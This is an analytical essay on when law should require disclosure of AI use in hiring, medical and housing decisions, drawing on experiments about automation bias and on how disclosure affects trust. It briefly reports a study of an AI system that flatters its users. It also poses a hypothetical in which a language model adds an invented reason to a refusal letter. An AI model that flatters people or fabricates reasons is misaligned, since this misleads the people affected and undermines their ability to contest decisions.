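The hiring experiment is a serious problem for that approach. Participants had every candidate's full résumé and about a minute to read each qualified one, a limit the researchers chose to match real screening. They could have justified almost any choice from the résumés, because the qualified candidates were about equally good. But for well-paid jobs, the recommendations changed at least 40% of decisions when the tool favoured one group exclusively. Ben's file may likewise support his rejection without being the reason for it.

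The equal qualifications also limit what the experiment shows. A recommendation can sway a decision most when the file doesn't clearly favour either candidate, and earlier research that Wilson and colleagues cite found less over-reliance on easy tasks. The tool never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded responses that chose him, so the experiment doesn't show how many participants would have followed the tool to an obviously bad choice. Real recruiters also face many easy decisions, so a real tool's influence across all applications is probably smaller than 40%, but it could be just as large for applicants near the cut-off.

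The experiment's milder conditions were closer to real systems. The researchers took the degree of bias from a simulation in which three language models ranked résumés. For well-paid jobs, the share of participants who chose mostly White candidates rose from 49% without AI to 75% with recommendations biased to that degree, which was close to the rate at which the tool favoured White candidates.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of extra evidence by randomly giving some radiologists the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI did not have. The history made radiologists slightly more accurate but had no significant effect on how much the AI changed their estimates.

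So access to the evidence should improve decisions, but it doesn't show that the tool had no influence. However, all the radiologists could see the X-ray, and no study here compares people who have the file with people who see only the score. People without the file might well rely on the score far more, so the legal requirement may be useful.

### A judgment recorded first

A judgment that the reviewer writes down before seeing the output has much better support than the other signs. That support is mostly logical, because the written judgment supplies the missing decision, D(0), as in Chloe's case. If a recruiter changes her mind after seeing a label, the record shows that too.

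In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists each read 50 cases without AI and then read the same cases again with it. Repetition alone might change a reading, so the researchers compared the results with two other designs. In one, radiologists never saw the same patient twice. In the other, they saw each patient four times, with at least two weeks between readings to let them forget the earlier ones. The researchers found no sign that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality, which makes it more credible that the AI caused the changes.

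The method works less well outside an experiment. A recruiter who knows that the label is coming may write down a careless first view and do her real thinking afterwards. Unless the software locks the first entry, she can also revise it to match. Someone who has used a tool for a year may have learned what it tends to reject, so even her "unaided" judgment reflects it. A recorded judgment proves that today's output didn't cause today's decision, but it can't rule out this slower influence.

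AI can also change a person's confidence in a decision without changing the decision itself. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then reassessed them after seeing the AI's output. Some changed only their confidence. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. A more confident radiologist might be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, even though her two recorded ratings would be the same.

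Recording a first judgment also takes time, since the recruiter has to read the whole file before the tool can save her any work. But an employer could estimate the tool's influence on decisions of that kind by having recruiters record a first judgment for only a random sample of applicants. The estimate wouldn't settle whether the tool swayed Ben's recruiter, but it would be far better evidence than her assurance that she made up her own mind.

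### Whether people can report their own reliance

Several legal tests rely in practice on how decision-makers describe their own decisions. New York City's rule depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, and a notice in Colorado must describe the tool's role in the decision.

After the hiring experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked participants how good and how important the recommendations had been. People who rated them as good or important tended to follow them more, but the recommendations also influenced many people who dismissed them. Among participants who called them poor, the probability of choosing mostly White candidates for a well-paid job was 44.6% lower when the tool favoured only non-White candidates than when there was no tool.

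Participants who said that the recommendations weren't important shifted their choices by only 4% on average when the tool's preferences matched racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when its preferences went against them. Their answer was therefore roughly accurate for one kind of biased tool and badly wrong for another. These results rest on a three-point scale and come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers offer as a guide for further work and not as a firm test.

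The trainees who reassessed mammograms gave more specific accounts. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, some said they trusted it more than themselves, and others gave another reason or an unclear one. The difference between the first two reasons matters because only a radiologist who looks again and sees the spot, rather than deferring to the AI, has new evidence of her own. But nobody can check whether these explanations match what happened in the trainees' minds.

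A decision-maker's honest statement that she would have decided the same way without the AI is weak evidence that it didn't influence her. An honest admission that it did is probably more reliable, at least when she can remember changing her mind.

### Screening, ordering and summaries

In all the experiments above, a human saw every case along with a tool's output about it. These experiments therefore leave out some of the most important ways a tool can affect people.

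The recruiter never saw Ana's file because of its rank, so there is no human decision about her to compare with the tool's. A record of how often the recruiter overrides the tool would cover only the 60 applicants who got through. To estimate the effect of screening, someone would have to read some of the rejected files. Suppose the recruiter reads a random 34 of the 340 unread applications without seeing their ranks, and would have shortlisted three of them. That suggests the tool screened out about 30 people she would have wanted, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 80. Even without the tool, she might not have shortlisted 30 more people, because she may have time to read only 60 applications.

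A tool can influence a recruiter more subtly by showing her every application but putting those it prefers at the top. She may read the first 20 carefully and skim the last 20, or fill the places before she reaches the end. The tool hasn't made a recommendation for her decisions to match. An experiment could test for this influence by shuffling the order for some recruiters and checking whether the same application does better near the top. None of the studies above did this, so they provide no evidence on whether a recruiter's authority or training would protect the people at the bottom of the list. Colorado's draft presumption covers a ranking or a screening output if it is consistent with the decision, but an employer can present a list in some order without calling it a ranking.

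Dev's summary contained no advice, so the recruiter couldn't agree or disagree with it. Its influence depends on what it left out and the tone of what it kept. The language models that write such summaries are also the least tested systems here. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the plausible worry that people defer more to their fluent, assured prose, but reports that none of the studies it found tested this directly. The results from bail formulas and a 2019 image classifier can't settle the question, because those tools gave a number or a category, which a sceptical user can set aside while she reads the file. A summary is harder to set aside when it is the only thing she has read.

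An employer could test its summaries by giving recruiters the full application for some candidates and only the summary for others, again by lottery. It could also give two groups of recruiters the same summary, but include one relevant qualification for only one group. If recruiters chose people like Dev noticeably more often when they read the full application, the summaries would be keeping some of those people from getting interviews, even though no recruiter had followed a machine's recommendation to reject them.

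## How high the threshold should be

An employer could use a lottery to measure how much its tool sways its recruiters, but most lawmakers can't wait for thousands of employers to do this. They have to choose a threshold without knowing how much influence most tools have. They can take four positions, each of which relies on at least one doubtful premise.

### Disclose any use

The argument for telling people about every use of AI goes like this:

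1. People can have good reasons to care about AI even when it changes nothing, like the mortgage applicant whose lender rated her honesty from her face.
2. Nobody can reliably tell whether an output influenced a particular decision, including the person who made it.
3. An inspector can check whether an organisation used AI from a list of its software.
4. A notice costs little, and people who don't care can ignore it.

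The first premise has some support. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite a 2023 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a notice about a trivial use can change what people do. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. When the advertisement mentioned AI for administrative work, average willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 on a five-point scale. For diagnostic AI it fell to 3.16, but the difference between the two uses wasn't statistically significant. So a doctor who discloses that her billing software uses AI could lose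 patients to one who uses the same software without disclosing it.

A legislature can meet much of this objection by limiting the rule to serious decisions. People seem to distinguish between decisions when researchers ask them directly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes research in which people judged algorithms and humans similarly for scheduling work but thought algorithms less fair for hiring.

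### Disclose any real contribution

A contribution test has a narrower aim, which is to help people contest decisions that AI may have got wrong:

1. People need notice mainly so that they can challenge a decision.
2. An error in an output can have harmed them only if the output contributed to the decision.
3. Having a human decide doesn't prevent this, as the experiments on recruiters and radiologists showed.
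4. Organisations can tell when an output contributed.

EPIC takes roughly this position in Colorado, where it wants the rules to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" doesn't exempt a decision. The fourth premise is a problem because most organisations have never measured what their tools contribute.

CCIA suggests several alternative indicators. One is whether removing the output would leave the result unchanged "in the substantial majority of cases". This is a sensible question that an experiment could answer, but it makes a poor threshold. If a tool changed the results of 500 out of 10,000 applicants, 95% of the results would be the same without it, so the employer wouldn't have to tell those 500 people about the tool's influence.

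It seems better to accept that the fourth premise is false and presume that the tool contributed to the decision unless the organisation has evidence that it didn't. Some people will then get notices about tools that didn't affect them, but that is a smaller mistake than leaving out all 500.

### Disclose only when AI replaced human judgment

Defenders of a replacement test can argue that it singles out what people mind most:

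1. People object above all to a decision that no human made.
2. A human who really decides can correct the tool's mistakes and answer for the result.
3. If notices are rare, people will pay attention to them.

Wang and colleagues provide good evidence for the first premise. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of hiring systems whose features varied at random. Job seekers were 25.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which AI screened applicants and a human then decided than one in which AI decided alone. The difference was 28.7 points when the AI only made suggestions to the human. Job seekers cared a lot about whether a human decided, and much less about which of these two roles the AI had. But every system in the experiment used AI, so it couldn't measure how many people would have preferred to avoid AI.

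The second premise is much weaker. In the hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people who had full authority and could read every résumé still followed biased recommendations. They could have justified their choices, probably sincerely, without knowing what had influenced them.

Rare notices can also mislead the people who don't get one. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier research found that when only some items carry a warning, readers find the others more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. A borrower who gets no notice might conclude that no AI assessed her. This is only an analogy, since the research concerned online content. The evidence is also mixed, as a study cited in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) found no such increase in the credibility of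 unlabelled misinformation.

### Stop asking about influence

A legislature could instead require notice for every serious decision, with a description of any software involved. Or it could drop notice about AI and give everyone reasons and a right to human review, whoever or whatever made the decision. The argument for the second version is:

1. A wrongful refusal does the same harm whether a person or a program made the mistake.
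2. Reasons help people spot mistakes, and a review can correct them, whatever the source.
3. An organisation can't escape the duty by playing down the AI's role.
4. Enough people will use these rights to make them worthwhile, but not so many that organisations can't cope.

Job seekers value the right to a human review and to an explanation. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, offering human review after a rejection made participants 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system. A meaningful explanation added 12.8 points, and an independent bias audit added 6.8. Participants valued review about as much when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 10%. That suggests people want a right of review partly for its own sake, though the researchers didn't tell participants how often a review would succeed. All the participants knew that AI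 was involved, so the experiment doesn't show that they would give up that knowledge in exchange for a review.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful because none of the studies described here measures how often people contest automated decisions. Suppose an employer rejects 9,900 of 10,000 applicants and a proper review takes 15 minutes. If 2% of those rejected ask for a review, the employer needs about 50 hours. If 40% ask, it needs 990 hours, and the reviews may become as superficial as the original screening. CCIA similarly fears that in Colorado, requests over shift changes would use up the time needed for requests from people who lost their jobs.

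The threshold based on stakes alone avoids this drawback but requires a definition of a serious decision. EPIC wants the affected person to decide whether an outcome was adverse, because an organisation has an interest in defining "adverse" narrowly. But an organisation can't know in advance how each person will see an outcome, so in practice it would have to notify everyone.

### What disclosure costs in trust

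All four positions look different if disclosure makes people distrust whoever discloses. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which they published in 2025 as *The transparency dilemma*. In every experiment, people placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the university's account of the work, gives three of the results:

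- Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

Only the grading example involves a decision about the people whose trust fell. Glessmer (2025), a researcher who blogs about teaching, reports that those students also trusted the professor less than one who had used a teaching assistant.

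Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its work. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, according to the journal's summary, OBHDP's *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

Medical studies have found smaller effects of the same kind. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) describes two studies that gave a total of 2,280 people identical advice and varied only its stated source. People rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic if the label named an AI, even if it also named a doctor. In the first study, both AI labels lowered reliability ratings by almost 0.3 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. In the second, people were also less willing to follow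 the AI-labelled advice, but about as many saved a link to the AI service as to the human one.

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) varied both who wrote the replies to patients' questions and who was labeled as the author. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a North Carolina health system's advisory panel were shown the replies. They preferred those written by AI, by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Yet labeling a reply as written by AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labeling it as written by a human, regardless of who had written it.

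So these people gave lower ratings because of the label rather than the quality of the text. That seems unfair to an honest doctor, but a patient who can't judge medical advice for herself has some reason to consider where it came from. A loss of trust isn't a good argument for silence, because if people would trust a decision less after learning how it was made, the information matters to them. Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure despite the lower ratings, partly because hiding AI use would add to the power clinicians already have over patients.

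The penalty may also shrink. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 participants. They concluded that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of the research method. The effects were smaller in more realistic studies. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the disclosure experiments it reviews, including Schilke and Reimann's, used only American, Dutch and British samples. It also notes that the effect in advertising was positive in some cases and negative in others.

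### Whether people read notices and use them

The evidence on whether people read notices is poor. Bioethics Today, judges and lobbyists all assume that people ignore long or frequent ones, but none of them measures whether they do.

There is slightly better evidence that a bare mention of AI does little for people who do read it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on an AI system that tends to flatter its users. A basic AI disclosure had no detectable effect on how people saw the system. Labels that warned about the flattery made people trust it slightly less, but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. People using such a system may already know it is AI, so a basic label could be more informative to a rejected job applicant than it was to them. Still, the experiment suggests that knowing about a specific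 weakness doesn't necessarily help people act on it.

A notice is more likely to be useful if the reader can act on it. Bioethics Today contrasts a chatbot that screens patients for depression, which a patient can decline, with software that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients and clinicians usually cannot opt out of the sepsis warnings, so a notice about them does little for the patient, who would benefit much more from evidence that the hospital tested the software.

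EPIC argues that a vague notice can be as useless as none, and asks for details such as the weight of each personal characteristic, the training data and the testing procedures. CCIA fears that too many notices would defeat the law's purpose. Both could be right, since a ten-part notice about every shift change would be detailed but almost certainly unread. A short notice in advance, with the details given only to people who got a bad result, would partly address both concerns.

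### Whether a threshold changes what firms do

Critics of high thresholds expect firms to avoid disclosure by adding a nominal reviewer or renaming a ranking tool "decision support", while critics of low thresholds expect firms to give up useful software rather than disclose it. There is little direct evidence of either response.

GEICO is the clearest documented example of a company adjusting to a threshold. It cut back the notices it sent to insurance customers, but nothing in the case suggests that it also changed its prices to avoid sending them.

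In other cases, the firms' motives are unclear. Uber and many of the employers that the ICO studied seem to have overstated how much humans were involved in their decisions. This doesn't establish that they invented the human role to avoid a duty, because firms also keep nominal reviewers out of habit or to reassure customers. Firms in New York City that gave no notice may be evading the duty, exempt from it or not using AI.

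The remaining claims are predictions. CCIA warns that a broad rule in Colorado might lead employers to move staff elsewhere or return to inconsistent manual methods, but it gives no example of an employer that has done so. EPIC's fear that firms will exploit loopholes is also a prediction, since the Colorado law hasn't taken effect.

Researchers could partly test how the threshold affects disclosure by comparing what the same national employer tells applicants in Chicago and in New York City. If the employer uses a tool the same way in both cities but discloses it only in Chicago, the threshold is probably the reason, since Illinois requires disclosure of almost any use.

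### When the discloser judges its own case

Under a contribution or replacement test, the organisation is the first to decide whether it must disclose. It also holds the only records that could prove that decision wrong, and it may lose trust by disclosing.

Wu and colleagues model a similar problem on content platforms, where creators must label AI-generated work. Creators lose some of their audience's trust if they label the work, but if they hide AI's role, they risk detection, a penalty and a greater loss of trust.

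Suppose disclosing a scoring tool would cost an employer $20,000 a year in lost applicants and extra work, and getting caught hiding it would cost $100,000. Hiding the tool pays if the chance of getting caught each year is below 20%. Now suppose the threshold is so vague that an employer who gets caught has an even chance of persuading the regulator that the duty never applied. The expected cost of getting caught falls to $50,000, and hiding the tool pays if the chance of getting caught is below 40%. A vague threshold can therefore undo the effect of a large fine.

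In the model, a platform's best policy moves from strict deterrence to partial screening and eventually to no enforcement as AI improves. That result doesn't apply well to regulators, because the platform is maximising its profit and a regulator is supposed to protect the people affected. More usefully, Schilke and Reimann argue from their experiments in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that compulsory disclosure needs strong enforcement, since otherwise only those who comply lose trust.

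Regulators have several ways to reduce the discloser's advantage:

| Remedy | What it provides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of influence | The side with the records has to produce them | Notices to some people whom the tool didn't affect |
| Automatic logs | Evidence of who opened which file, when and for how long | Close monitoring of staff, and more personal data to protect |
| Judgment recorded before the output | Evidence of whether the decision changed | Staff time, which the tool was meant to save |
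| Outside audit | An estimate of influence that doesn't depend on the firm's word | Fees, and access to confidential files |

Logs are the easiest to obtain because most software already keeps them. They can reveal a recruiter who rejected 50 people in two minutes, but not one who read every file and deferred to the label anyway. Staff who know the firm is timing them may also leave files open without reading them.

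Recording a first judgment gives better evidence but takes much more time. At five minutes each, a recruiter would need about 33 hours to record judgments on all 400 applicants in the invented firm. A random tenth would take under three and a half hours. Forty judgments are too few to reveal a small effect, but an employer that filled 20 such jobs a year would collect 800. An outside auditor could choose the sample, which would make it harder for the employer to pick convenient cases, and check that nobody altered the entries.

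An individual applicant cannot learn from any of this whether the tool changed her result. The presumption is more useful to her because she gets a notice while the cause is still uncertain. The two remedies work well together, since an employer with good evidence from its samples could show that a tool has almost no effect and stop sending notices about it. The biggest practical advantage of an any-use rule is that it needs much less of this procedure.

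### A letter that AI writes after the decision

Suppose a housing officer reads a family's application for a subsidised flat, decides to refuse it and records the refusal. She then gives her notes to a language model, which drafts a letter explaining why.

An any-use rule would require notice to the family. A replacement test would not, because she made the decision herself. A contribution test apparently would not either, because she refused the family before using AI. CCIA wants Colorado's rules to confirm that drafting tools don't materially influence decisions. A rule based on stakes alone would require notice because the decision concerns housing, which is a serious matter.

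But the draft can still harm the family. Suppose the officer refused the family because another had waited longer, but the model adds to the letter that the family's income is irregular. The sentence sounds plausible, so she signs the letter. The family spends its appeal proving that its income is steady, and loses. AI had no influence on the refusal, but a test that considers only the outcome misses that it ruined the family's chance to contest it.

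The case also poses a problem for proposals to replace notice with reasons. Reasons should show what the decision-maker thought, but the ones in this letter may be only plausible text generated by a language model. The simplest remedy is to require the officer to write her real reasons in a sentence or two when she records the refusal, and to check the letter against them. This would help the family more than a line stating that AI drafted the letter.

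Learning that AI drafted a dismissal notice may also make people trust the manager less. Schilke and Reimann asked 94 participants to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a colleague's dismissal notice. Those who learned that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust rating of 2.38, against 2.81 from the others. They also saw him as less committed and less authentic. The participants were imagining a colleague's dismissal, not their own, but a dismissed worker might feel the same. This loss of trust is a good reason for managers to write such letters themselves, but a weaker reason for a legal duty to disclose, because the worker can't do much with the information.

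### When nearly every task involves AI

If staff use AI for nearly all their reading and writing, a rule requiring disclosure of any AI use will put a notice on almost every decision, and the notice will no longer help anyone choose between employers or banks. For serious decisions, the rule will give the same result as one based on stakes alone, so lawmakers might as well adopt that simpler rule and focus on what the notice contains.

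Disclosure might at least come to reduce trust less. The face-evaluation paper describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Being told that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. If everyone discloses, there may be no human-only competitor to make the honest firm look bad. Schilke and Reimann also expect the loss of trust to shrink as AI use becomes routine.

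A contribution test would still distinguish a ranking from a spell-checker, but its baseline would become harder to define. A recruiter who has used summaries for five years may no longer have a way of working without them, so asking her to read 60 full applications unaided would measure how well she handles an unfamiliar task. Regulators might have to compare one tool with another, as the Supreme Court compared a customer's credit score with a neutral one.

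The replacement test would still be easy to apply to Ana, whose file nobody opened, but much harder to apply to people like Dev, whose recruiter uses her own judgment on material that AI has selected and written. If cases like his became the norm, the test would either cover most office decisions or count them as human decisions because someone read the summary.

A right to reasons and review applies however common AI is, but it needs a reviewer who can work without AI. Colorado's August draft would require this. An employer whose recruiters read only summaries would have to keep some people in practice at reading whole applications and pay for the extra time that takes.
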